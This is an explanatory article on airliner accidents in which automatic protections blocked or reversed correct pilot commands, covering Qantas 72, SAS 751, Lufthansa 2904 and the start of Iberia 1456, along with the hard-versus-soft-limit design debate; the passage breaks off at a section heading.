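# Accidents in which automatic protections overrode correct human commands

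## What protective automation is and when it counts as overriding a correct command

Protective automation is any function that acts unprompted to keep a system out of a state its designers judged dangerous. Airliners depend on it heavily, and it usually works. It went wrong on 7 October 2008 on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean with 315 people on board. The aircraft's nose dropped sharply, a movement the captain, Kevin Sullivan, later described to the trade publication AIN (2017) as "violent, without warning". Sullivan pulled back on the sidestick, the small lever Airbus pilots use to steer. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) final report on the accident, found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds.

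The aircraft was nowhere near a stall, but its computers were working from a false measurement. Functions meant to keep the nose from rising too far pushed it down, and the aircraft blocked Sullivan's correct command. Understanding how that can happen, and which other accidents are of the same kind, requires a little aerodynamics and some vocabulary.

### Stalls, flight computers and limits

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the pitch angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast can have a level nose and a high angle of attack. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the airflow over the wing becomes turbulent and lift drops quickly. This is called a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose.

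On an A330, the angle of attack is typically 2 or 3 degrees in cruise and between 1 and 10 degrees over a whole flight, according to the ATSB. Vanes on the forward fuselage measure it by lining up with the airflow. Like most aircraft types, the A330 did not display the angle to the pilots, so they could not directly see that the computers were using a wrong value.

Fly-by-wire control replaces the mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Computers read the pilot's input and send electrical signals to the surfaces. Airbus brought the digital form into airline service with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in the 1990s. Because every command passes through a computer, software can change it. Envelope protection does this to keep the aircraft within set limits. Airbus (2023) lists limits on angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank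 and load factor (the force of a manoeuvre on the structure, in multiples of gravity, or g). Another protection adds engine thrust when the aircraft is running short of speed and height.

Airbus uses the term "law" for a set of rules by which the computers turn stick movements into control-surface movements. Normal law includes all the protections. After certain failures the system falls back to alternate law. On the A330 of 2008, alternate law had no stall protection and used different logic for some of the other protections. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the surfaces follow the stick and no protection remains. Airbus states that normal law remains active after any single failure. Airbus (2023) reported that it has made more protections available in alternate law since 2020.

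A protection can fail by acting when the danger is absent (a false activation) or by not acting when the danger is present (a missed activation). Making one rarer tends to make the other more common. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a 1991 NASA memorandum by Charles Billings, describes this tradeoff in warning systems, where greater sensitivity brings more false warnings but fewer failures to warn. More complex software can ease the tradeoff, but it makes the system somewhat less dependable. Pilots who had heard too many false alarms from early ground-proximity systems came to distrust the real ones, with what Billings called tragic results.

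The A330's designers had to balance the risk of a false activation against the risk of a late response several times. In normal law, they set the stall warning at 23 degrees, a high setting meant to avoid needless alarms. The warning is a sound that leaves the response to the pilots. The stall protection acted at once when the aircraft was high up. Below 500 feet, where needlessly pushing the nose down leaves little room to recover, it acted only after the measured angle had stayed above the threshold for two seconds. That delay reduces the chance of a false activation near the ground but raises the chance of a late response to a real stall.

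Designers can also limit a protection's authority, meaning how far, how fast and how often it may move a control. This reduces the harm the protection does when it activates wrongly, but also makes it less effective when the danger is real.

### The test

An accident belongs with Qantas 72 if it meets three conditions:

- The function that acted was protective.
- The person's command was sound, given the true state of the system.
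- The machine blocked, weakened or reversed that command.

The second condition applies to the command, not the reasoning behind it. Investigators can usually reconstruct the true state afterwards from recorders and wreckage, whereas the crew may have had only contradictory instruments and a few seconds. A correct command given for a poor reason therefore meets the condition, but a sensible response to a false reading does not if it makes things worse. A correct command in one emergency also does not show that pilots are generally right more often than the protection.

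The third condition separates an override, which acts on the command itself, from a refusal. In a refusal, the machine does not do what a person asks, but the person is still free to get it done another way. The distinction can become unclear when that takes longer than the emergency allows.

The overrides have two causes. In some cases, the function receives false data and takes an action that would have been right if the data were true. In others, the data are accurate, but the function acts wrongly because its designers did not foresee the situation. Billings made a similar distinction between automation that operated unreliably and automation that operated as designed in circumstances where the design was unsafe.

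Automatic protections that override correct commands are older than fly-by-wire. After the Second World War, some propeller aircraft carried a device that sensed a loss of thrust in a failing engine and, without warning the pilot, turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. Billings records several accidents in which such devices shut down working engines when the crew needed the power. The Piper Arrow, a light aircraft, had a milder problem with its rule for lowering the landing gear. Because pilots sometimes forgot to lower the gear, a device did it for them when engine power and airspeed were both low. A pilot flying slowly on purpose at altitude would produce the same readings with no intention of landing. Piper provided a bypass switch for this case, but the pilot had to keep pressing it, which was difficult with both hands already busy.

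The right repair depends on the cause. Better sensors, or better comparison between sensors, can fix false sensing but not a bad rule. The two causes can overlap. The ATSB attributed the Qantas dive to a combination of false data from one unit and a gap in the logic of the software that should have screened the data out.

### Cases at the edge

The crash of Air France flight 447, which often comes up in arguments about cockpit automation, does not count as an override of a correct command. The aircraft, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the controls dropped to alternate law, without stall protection. The pilot flying then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. This command was wrong, and the control system did not block it. The accident is closer to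 a missed activation. It also shows the drawback of a sensible precaution, since a protection that switches off when its data look doubtful avoids acting on false readings but is unavailable if the pilot makes a mistake.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had left out hardware interlocks that earlier models had, and relied on software that contained errors. These accidents do not count as overrides because the safeguard that should have stopped the beam was missing, and no safeguard blocked the operators' commands.

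Other accidents count only in part, because the crew had made mistakes before the automation intervened. The pilots of Lufthansa 2904, who could not brake after touchdown at Warsaw in 1993, had landed fast and far down the runway. Their command to brake was still correct, and the aircraft still withheld the brakes. But the delay might have been harmless after a better landing, so the accident cannot be blamed entirely on the automation. In the case of Qantas 72, by contrast, the ATSB called the crew's responses "timely and appropriate".

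### Hard limits, soft limits and who is in command

Aircraft makers have disagreed since fly-by-wire arrived about whether a pilot should be able to overrule a protection. Airbus chose hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the protection is working. Boeing traditionally chose soft limits, which the pilot can exceed with deliberate extra effort. In Evans's magazine column *Safety in Avionics* (1999), John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended hard limits. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for a pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, argued against them.

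Their argument centred on load. An airliner's design limit is 2.5 g, and its structure can take 50 per cent more, about 3.8 g. An Airbus pilot cannot exceed 2.5 g. In a Boeing 777 the controls grow heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can still pull past the limit. The 777 also has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control. Rogers wanted pilots to have this freedom because overloading the aircraft may damage it, but hitting the ground certainly will.

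Supporters of soft limits pointed to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985, dropping from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in roughly two minutes. The crew exceeded 5 g during the recovery, and the stresses tore off large parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. Lauber replied that an Airbus A340 would never have reached that point, because its low-speed protection would have made it descend to maintain speed long before the upset. Both claims may well be true, since Lauber was talking about preventing a dive rather than recovering from one, so the case does not settle much.

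Lauber argued that hard limits address the two causes of most fatal accidents, loss of control and flying a sound aircraft into the ground. When an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the best angle of attack for climbing, retract the speed brakes and apply take-off thrust. The pilot can pull at once without worrying about a stall or a broken wing, and according to Lauber loses less height than a pilot flying the manoeuvre by hand. Airline pilots rarely experience more than 1.25 g, so few of them have any feel for how an aircraft handles near its limits.

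Rogers proposed a button that would add half a g per press. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn the start of a stall into a full stall, and that there were no data on which to base training for the button. But there were also no data to show that pilots would misuse it.

Lauber also compared hard limits to anti-skid brakes, which take over from the driver or pilot and stop better. Rogers answered that a pilot can switch the anti-skid off. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists anti-lock brakes and airbags among the functions that have to act too quickly for human control, and calls for extremely careful design and testing of them. A pilot pulling away from a hillside has at least a little more time to act than an airbag does.

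Regulations make the pilot answerable for the safety of the flight and give the pilot almost unlimited authority to secure it. Billings concluded from this that the human operator must be in command. To command, Billings reasoned, pilots must be involved in the operation, which requires that they be informed, and the automation must be predictable enough for them to notice when it goes wrong. Billings also wanted people in command because weather and equipment do not always behave as designers expect, and people can reason their way through failures that nobody foresaw. On this view, hard limits give ultimate command to the designers, who are not on board.

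Billings allowed exceptions to this principle. He accepted that automation could take over in situations defined beforehand, but advised against removing the pilot's authority to exceed normal limits "without truly compelling reasons". In the memorandum he favored soft limits and cited several flights on which pilots had exceeded the g limit and nearly always managed to land the damaged aircraft. He also cited an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision, but that example is weak because the A320's normal law allows 67 degrees. Billings conceded that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either philosophy. Lauber and Rogers, both thanked in the memorandum for their help, still disagreed eight years later.

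The link between responsibility and control has lasted. FAA (2020), a set of slides from the American aviation regulator, states that if the pilot is responsible for safety, the design must let the pilot intervene as needed. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes a 2015 handbook for Boeing's principle that the pilot is "the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane". Boeing departed sharply from that principle with MCAS, the function on the 737 MAX that repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

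There is much less dispute about whether to have protections at all. Airbus reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners equipped with them. Those aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the protections. The figure also doesn't show whether hard or soft limits are safer, because Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with envelope protection. An industry recommendation reproduced in SKYbrary's *SE040* calls for protection against stalls and excessive bank on new designs "using hard or soft limits", and leaves the choice to the manufacturer.

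Lauber and Rogers were arguing about whether a pilot should ever exceed a correct limit when the protection is working. On Qantas 72, the limit was correct but the angle-of-attack measurement was wrong. Rogers's half-g button would not have helped Sullivan, because it would not have corrected that measurement. A switch like the 777's might have helped if Sullivan had understood the fault and reached the switch within two seconds.

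## SAS 751 (1991): thrust raised while the pilots were reducing it

Each throttle lever on Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight 751 had a switch that would have shut off the automatic system that was raising thrust while the pilots reduced it. The pilots did not press either switch because they did not know the system existed.

The aircraft, an MD-81 with 129 people on board, took off from Stockholm's Arlanda airport for Copenhagen on 27 December 1991. Both engines failed within 78 seconds, and the crew made a forced landing in a field, which everyone survived. The system that raised the thrust, Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), was meant to help a crew that had lost one engine. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) reconstructs the flight almost second by second from its recorders.

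### From ice to surging

The aircraft had arrived from Zurich the night before with about 2.5 tonnes of very cold fuel in each wing tank. The fuel chilled the wings, and moisture froze on them as clear ice, which is hard to see. A technician noticed ice at about two in the morning but had no instructions to tell the next shift. Later a mechanic climbed a ladder, put one knee on the left wing and felt its front part by hand, but found only slush because the ice lay further back, out of reach. A ground crew then sprayed the aircraft with 850 litres of de-icing fluid, and nobody checked the wings again.

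An MD-81 carries its engines on the rear fuselage, behind the inner part of the wings. At lift-off the ice broke loose and the engines sucked it in. The ice dented eight of the 34 fan blades at the front of the left engine and seven in the right, where more of the damage was at the blade tips. Damaged blade tips disturb the airflow, which can make an engine surge at high power.

In a running jet engine, the compressor pushes air into a combustion section that is already at high pressure. If a disturbance leaves the compressor unable to match that pressure, the air suddenly reverses direction, which is called a surge. The pressure then drops, and a healthy engine recovers at once. If the disturbance persists, as it does with bent blades, the pressure builds back up and the engine surges again.

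Reducing power lowers the pressure that the compressor has to work against, so repeated surges normally stop if the cut is large enough. Adding power makes the surges more violent, and each surge puts great heat and mechanical strain on the engine.

### The 78 seconds

Times here run from rotation, when the captain began to raise the nose. Three seconds later the cockpit microphone picked up a faint hum, which the captain heard but could not identify. At 25 seconds, with the aircraft in cloud at 1,124 feet and the captain flying by hand, the right engine surged for the first time. The crew felt bangs, vibration and jerks like repeated heavy braking.

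One second after that surge, the autothrottle changed mode. This system moves the throttle levers automatically, and until then it had been holding them still. A small display showed the change, but neither pilot noticed. At 35 seconds the first officer said he thought the problem was a compressor stall, another term for a surge. At about the same time, both levers began to move forward.

The vibration made the digital engine displays hard to read, but the pilots traced the trouble to the right engine. At 43 seconds the captain pulled its thrust lever back by about 10 per cent of its travel. ATR had already moved the lever forward by about 7 per cent, so according to the Board of Accident Investigation this left it only 3 per cent below its take-off position. The engine kept surging. When the captain let go, the lever began moving forward again. According to the recorder data, it was at about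 68 per cent of full travel just after the captain pulled it back and at 96 per cent 26 seconds later.

The left lever had been advancing too. At 64 seconds, with that lever at 89 per cent, the left engine also began to surge, which the pilots never realised. A few seconds earlier, they had tried and failed to engage the autopilot, setting off a spoken warning that continued for most of the flight. At the back of the cabin, an off-duty SAS captain told a flight attendant that the right engine was surging. She called the cockpit about ten seconds before the engines failed, but nobody answered.

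The right engine broke up at 76 seconds, after surging for 51 seconds. The left engine broke up at 78 seconds, after surging for only 14 seconds, but at higher power, which put greater forces on it. A separate automatic system would send extra fuel to both engines when their fan speeds differed greatly. It had probably activated about a second before the right engine lost thrust, and the Board thought this might have hastened the left engine's failure.

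The aircraft reached 3,318 feet and began to glide. Another SAS captain, who was travelling as a passenger, came forward to help. He extended the flaps and repeatedly urged the flight's captain to look straight ahead. The aircraft came out of the cloud less than 300 metres above the ground, and the flight's captain chose a field to land in, roughly in line with their path. Trees tore off most of the right wing, the tail struck the ground and the fuselage broke into three pieces, but there was no fire. Eight people were seriously injured.

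### Why a surge set off ATR

Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) was designed for a take-off procedure that SAS did not use. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Training, Deicing and Emergency Checklist Linked in MD-81 Accident Following Clear-ice Ingestion* (1993) explains that many airlines had begun cutting thrust soon after take-off to comply with noise rules. If an engine failed during the cutback, the aircraft would be left climbing on one engine at reduced thrust. After the FAA commented on these procedures, ATR was added to the aircraft type to raise the remaining engine's thrust automatically. It was certified in March 1983 and became standard equipment, even for airlines that did not use the procedure.

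ATR relied on two measurements. The engine pressure ratio, the pressure at the engine's outlet divided by the pressure at its inlet, serves as a measure of thrust. The fan speed is a percentage of a reference value. ATR armed itself when three conditions held:

- The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, was in take-off mode for pitch.
- The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
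- Both engines were below the pressure ratio for go-around thrust, the setting for climbing away from an abandoned landing.

Once armed, it activated if the engines' pressure ratios differed by 0.25 or more while their fan speeds differed by 7 per cent or more in the same direction. (It had other triggers too, but this is the one that mattered here.)

An engine's pressure ratio and fan speed drop when it fails, but they also drop during a surge, when the airflow briefly reverses. At the first surge, the left engine showed a pressure ratio of 1.943 and a fan speed of 97.9 per cent, against 1.657 and 78.5 per cent for the right. The differences of 0.286 and 19.4 percentage points were well past both thresholds. The measurements were accurate, but the rule was faulty because it could not distinguish a surging engine from a failed one. According to the Board of Accident Investigation, when the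 FAA approved ATR it had not foreseen that a surge could activate the system.

ATR's response was also suited to a dead engine. It switched the autothrottle to go-around thrust, and the autothrottle always moved both levers together by the same amount. Advancing the lever of a stopped engine does little harm, but here the engine that had triggered ATR was still running and received more power.

The ice damage also made the increase larger. The autothrottle advanced the levers to reach a target pressure ratio, and the damaged fans were producing a lower ratio than normal for the power being used, so reaching the target took more throttle. The target also rose as the aircraft climbed.

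### A system that SAS did not know it had

ATR had no warning light of its own. Pilots could detect it by a mode label changing from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", a take-off button going dark while a go-around button lit up, and the levers moving. All these signs were easy to miss in a shaking cockpit, particularly for pilots who had no reason to look for them.

The Board found no one at SAS who knew of ATR. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had described the function in two manuals that the Board said "every operator is obliged to know". In one of them the description came under a heading about noise-abatement procedures, so an airline that did not use those procedures had little reason to read it. The name ATR did not appear in the manuals until 1992. McDonnell Douglas had also left the system out of the manual for its own delivery test flights. SAS pilots used a handbook that the airline had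 adapted from the manufacturer's, so they did not learn about the system either. Boeing later went further and omitted MCAS from the 737 MAX pilots' manuals altogether.

Automatic Thrust Restoration was about as easy to override as a protection can be. The captain could have held the levers against it or immediately switched off the autothrottle. But a pilot who doesn't know a system is acting has no reason to resist it, and in an emergency it is easy to overlook a lever moving slowly forward after it has been released.

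The crew had a checklist for a surging engine that would have dealt with ATR even if they did not know about ATR. The first step was to turn the autothrottle off, and the second was to reduce thrust, to idle if necessary. The first officer took out the binder, but nobody consulted it. SAS neither required pilots to memorise these steps nor included them in simulator training. When the investigators tried using the checklist in a simulator, reaching the first step took about as long as the engines had lasted on the flight.

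SAS had also warned its pilots against acting in haste after the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine and crashed near Kegworth, England, in January 1989. The warning may help explain why the captain reduced thrust only slightly.

### How much of the blame belongs to ATR

The captain was right to reduce thrust on the right engine, but he reduced it too little. ATR first offset most of the reduction and then reversed it, so this counts as an override. It is less certain that the override destroyed the right engine. The Board of Accident Investigation could not establish that the same 10 per cent cut, made from the original lever position, would have stopped the surging, though a larger cut probably would have.

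The evidence that Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) contributed to the engine failures is stronger for the left engine, although the captain had given that engine no command for ATR to override. The Board concluded that the left engine would probably not have surged if its thrust had stayed at the original setting. ATR probably turned a problem with one engine into the loss of both. The Board thought that neither engine would have failed, and the aircraft could have returned to Arlanda, if the left engine had been left alone and the right throttled back far enough.

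Another SAS MD-81, de-iced by the same crew, left Arlanda for Oslo 18 minutes after flight 751, also with clear ice on its wings. It landed safely, but mechanics later had to replace five dented fan blades in its left engine. Ice damage therefore did not always cause a crash, though the comparison is rough because this aircraft had fewer damaged blades and only one affected engine.

The Board attributed the accident to SAS's inadequate instructions and routines for removing clear ice. SAS had known of the problem since 1985, and in a December 1988 bulletin it told its pilots that clear ice was the greatest current threat to flight safety. The Board listed automatic thrust restoration (ATR) and the pilots' lack of training in recognising and stopping engine surges as contributory causes.

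The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, put more of the responsibility on the crew. In a letter appended to the Board of Accident Investigation's report, Thomas Haueter of the NTSB argued that the pilots' actions had contributed to the accident. The first officer and two off-duty SAS pilots in the cabin had recognised a surge, and the captain had reduced thrust, apparently to clear it. Haueter took this as a sign that SAS had trained its pilots for surges. He wrote that the proper response was well known, and that using the checklist would have deactivated ATR and reduced the damage. He saw no support for the finding that nobody at SAS knew of ATR, since the manuals described it. He also thought most of the manufacturer's comments on the draft were worth considering, except those on the overhead bins.

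The last objection shows, as the Board accepted, that SAS should have known about ATR, but not that anyone there knew about it. The argument about training is stronger, because the crew identified the surge within about ten seconds. But a pilot can identify a surge without knowing how far to pull the lever back, or that it will move forward again when released. Haueter was right that following the checklist would have disconnected ATR, but he conceded that events may have overwhelmed the crew.

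On 23 April 1992 the FAA ordered an addition to the aircraft's flight manual, warning that a surge could activate ATR and telling pilots to disconnect the autothrottle first if an engine surged during take-off. The Board also wanted a way to deactivate ATR on aircraft whose operators did not use the noise procedure, and asked that pilots memorise the first steps for dealing with a surge and practise them regularly in the simulator.

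## Lufthansa 2904 (1993): brakes withheld because the aircraft did not register its landing

The pilots of SAS 751 could have shut off ATR with a switch on either throttle lever, but the pilots of Lufthansa flight 2904 had no such switch. Their aircraft, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. For nine seconds after its right wheels touched the runway, its automatic systems blocked the devices that should have slowed it down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The instructor in the right-hand seat died in the impact, and a passenger died from the smoke.

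The problem was the rule for deciding whether the aircraft had landed. Nothing on the aircraft had broken, and the sensors measured correctly, unlike those on Qantas 72.

### The conditions for releasing the brakes

An airliner has three main means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that swing up to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. Wheel brakes work as they do on a car, and depend on the weight pressing the tyres onto the runway. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives a separate condition for each, which applied once the pilots had asked for the device:

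- The ground spoilers extended if a load of at least 6,300 kg had compressed the shock-absorbing strut on each of the two main landing gears, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers opened only if both struts had compressed. Wheel speed did not count.
- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both main gears had reached 80 per cent of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.

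Elsewhere the same document gives 72 knots as the threshold for the wheel brakes too, but its technical description rules this out.

Pilots could not override the limits on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency. They could make the wheel brakes available at once by switching off the anti-skid system, but this also disabled the function that stops the wheels from locking.

The pilots' manual did not explain most of this. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin reproduced its entry on the spoilers in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*. The entry said only that the spoilers extend at "MLG touch down" (main landing gear touchdown). It gave no minimum load and mentioned 72 knots only for take-off. A pilot who felt the wheels touch would have expected the spoilers to extend.

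### The landing

The captain at the controls was returning after 90 days without flying, and the instructor was checking his performance. The crew knew that earlier arrivals had met windshear on the approach, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed as a reserve. The control tower reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right. The captain lowered the right wing slightly to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels would touch first.

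The tower's wind information was out of date because a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had shifted behind the aircraft. At touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the permitted maximum of 10. The aircraft had descended through 50 feet at an airspeed of 159 knots, while the normal approach speed for its weight was about 130. It floated above the 2,800-metre runway for some distance before its right wheels touched down 770 metres along it.

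The flight recorder shows what followed:

| Seconds after right wheels touched | Distance along runway (m) | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main gear touches and its strut compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Reverse levers at full |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left strut compresses, releasing spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully extended |
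| 12 | 1,756 | 144 | Reversers begin to move |
| about 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | 2,783 | 72 | End of runway |

The captain tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched down. When the brakes did not respond, he asked the instructor to help. The reversers stayed locked because the left strut had not compressed. Wheel speed could have released the spoilers, but the left wheels were not firmly on the ground and the right wheels were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water instead of gripping the runway and spinning up. The low wheel speed also kept the brakes off.

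Clive Leyman was a former British Aerospace chief engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), he estimated that the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes when the nose wheel touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, enough to compress one strut but not both, which needed 12.6 tonnes between them. He calculated that the release would have come about four seconds late even if the captain had landed with the wings level.

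The rule was therefore circular for a fast landing, because the aircraft needed the spoilers to put enough weight on its wheels for the spoilers to extend. Allowing the wheel brakes to work without the spoilers would have helped little. Leyman put the friction between the tyres and the runway at about a tenth of the weight on the wheels, so with 9.3 tonnes on them the brakes could have decelerated the aircraft at less than 0.02 g. Once the spoilers were up, the deceleration peaked at 0.28 g.

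### Why the rule was strict

Spoilers that deploy in flight take away lift, and a thrust reverser that deploys in flight can be worse. In May 1991 a reverser deployed on Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok. The aircraft broke up, and everyone on board died.

The Risks Digest (1993), an online forum on computer hazards, carried a *Flight International* report that described both locks on the A320 as safeguards against deployment in flight. Ladkin added a bracketed note tracing the reverser lock to the conclusions of the Lauda Air investigation. But the Warsaw aircraft dated from 1990, so the lock may be older than the Lauda Air crash. Either way, the lock was there to prevent a reverser from deploying in flight, as one did in that crash.

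Reverse thrust is also hard to cancel. Airbus' *thrust reverser selection means full stop* explains that the engine computer holds an engine at idle until its reverser has closed again, so a crew that selects reverse and then tries to take off could lose control. Requiring weight on both main gears prevents the reversers from opening during a bounce, or when one wheel briefly touches the runway and the aircraft is about to fly again. But it also delays them when the aircraft is down for good and its wings are still carrying most of the weight. A looser rule would shorten that delay but raise the risk of the reversers opening when the aircraft is about to fly again.

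The delay would normally have been short. According to Leyman, the logic worked properly at airspeeds up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left only 3. The manual's limit and the aircraft's were each defensible, but Leyman thought a 3-knot margin was too small in gusty weather.

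In the same issue of The Risks Digest, Ladkin called the accident "a failure of requirements specification", because load on the wheels and wheel speed are only indirect signs of a landing. He suggested instead releasing the devices when the aircraft was very close to the ground, in its landing configuration, and the pilot had selected spoilers and reverse. That rule would have worked at Warsaw, but it would also have let a pilot open the reversers while still a few feet in the air, and it would have relied on a height measurement that could be wrong.

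### How far the rule caused the accident

The Main Commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause. It added that design features had limited the use of the brakes, and that the manual did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs. It criticized the crew for, among other things, switching off the weather radar, not acting on a cockpit display that showed the tailwind, and continuing a landing they could still have abandoned.

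The criticism about the tailwind is hard to answer, because the pilots discussed the wind change but landed anyway, with a tailwind well over the limit. Leyman added that their extra speed made little sense. If they believed the tower's report of a headwind, they should have expected the wind change to increase their airspeed, so they did not need the extra speed. If they did not believe it, they knew they were landing with far too much tailwind.

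The criticism that the crew should have abandoned the landing is fairer when applied to the approach than to the time on the runway. Airbus tells crews to complete the landing once they have selected reverse thrust, and this crew selected it four seconds after touchdown, so they had very little time to discover that the aircraft was not slowing down.

Ladkin (1996) defended the pilots, arguing that they had followed the handbook on windshear and that the handbook gave them no way to work out the longer landing distance. He also argued that a captain is legally responsible for a flight without necessarily being to blame when it goes wrong. This defence applies better to the added 20 knots than to the tailwind.

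Leyman's calculations give the best indication of how much each factor mattered. In his model, with nothing in its way, the aircraft would have stopped 3,160 metres from the start of the runway. He then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Stopping point (m) |
|---|---|
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 |
| No delay in releasing brakes and spoilers | 2,745 |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 |
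| Tailwind of 10 knots | 2,955 |

Either of the first two changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, with 100 metres or less to spare. In his text, Leyman attributes a stop at 2,510 metres to a quicker release, but that figure also assumes there was no aquaplaning. He argued that without aquaplaning the wheels would have spun up and released the spoilers early. This depends on his own version of the rule, which required only one main gear to be on the ground if its wheels were turning fast. The Main Commission's version required the wheels on both gears to be turning.

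Ladkin's method for analysing accidents uses a similar test, which draws on the philosopher David Lewis. According to *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, an event is a necessary causal factor if the accident would not have happened without it, with everything else staying the same. By Leyman's figures, both the braking rule and the excess speed pass this test.

Höhl and Ladkin (1997) applied the method to the whole accident and traced it back to 16 root factors, including the braking logic. They thought that commentators who called the logic the main cause were probably wrong. But they also held that necessary factors cannot be ranked, and on that view the Main Commission had no better grounds for putting the crew first. They also objected that the Commission's list of causes left out the runway surface and the earth bank, both the responsibility of the Polish authorities. The bank stood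 90 metres beyond the runway and carried a radio aerial. They argued that the overrun might have been a minor incident if that space had been clear. The Main Commission asked only that the authorities describe the bank in their published information for pilots.

The rule can be a cause of the accident even if it was programmed correctly. Ladkin distinguished errors in a system's requirements from errors in the software and hardware that implement those requirements. Engineers can in principle prove that a design meets its requirements, but they have no comparable way to prove that the requirements cover every situation in which the system will operate, so they must rely on checklists, experience and review. The A320's requirements did not handle the combination of a fast landing on one main gear, a flooded runway and a tailwind.

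### Loosening the rule

A partial remedy existed before the accident. In December 1993 Ladkin wrote in The Risks Digest that the change Airbus had reportedly agreed to was already available as an option and fitted to some A320s. Leyman told him that engineers had modified the landing gear and braking system 18 months to two years before the crash, and had not regarded the changes as a safety matter.

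The modification that became compulsory is called phased lift dumping. When one main strut has compressed and the pilot has selected reverse, the spoilers rise by only 10 degrees. This removes some of the lift and puts more weight on the wheels, which compresses the other strut and allows the spoilers to extend fully.

At Warsaw, the right strut compressed at touchdown, and the reverse levers reached full reverse four seconds later. If that strut stayed compressed, the partial spoilers could have started rising as much as five seconds before the full ones did, when the aircraft had about 400 metres more runway left. The aircraft would have used some of that extra distance while its lift fell.

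France made the function compulsory in August 1996 through the Direction Generale de l'Aviation Civile's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996). The American order, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), took effect in March 1998, four and a half years after the accident, and gave airlines 12 months to comply. It estimated that each aircraft would need about 17 hours of wiring work, at a cost of $1,020.

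Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist at City University in London, pointed out in a discussion recounted by Ladkin that engineers could instead reduce the load needed to trigger the switch on each strut. According to a pilot in the forum thread *A320 Auto Brake activation*, Airbus later extended the one-wheel rule, so that newer aircraft need only one main wheel on the ground and the engines at idle to partially deploy the spoilers. The pilot worried that this might also trigger the automatic wheel brakes while the aircraft was still rolling on one main gear in a strong crosswind.

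The Main Commission had asked Airbus to consider giving crews an emergency means of releasing the spoilers and reversers whatever the sensors showed. The French and American orders did not require one.

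## Iberia 1456 (2001): stall protection that blocked the pull-up before landing

On the night of 7 February 2001 another A320, Iberia flight 1456 from Barcelona, came in to land at Bilbao in gusty air with 143 people on board. Pilots normally raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, but the nose stayed down. The aircraft hit the runway while sinking at 1,200 feet per minute, and its recorder registered 4.75 g.

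The stall protection had activated, although the wing was well short of a stall. As at Warsaw, the sensors were working, and the fault was in the rule for activating the protection. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the final report of Spain's air accident commission, contains the formula for that rule. Under the formula, a hard pull on the stick could itself activate the protection that limited the pull-up.

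### The last seconds

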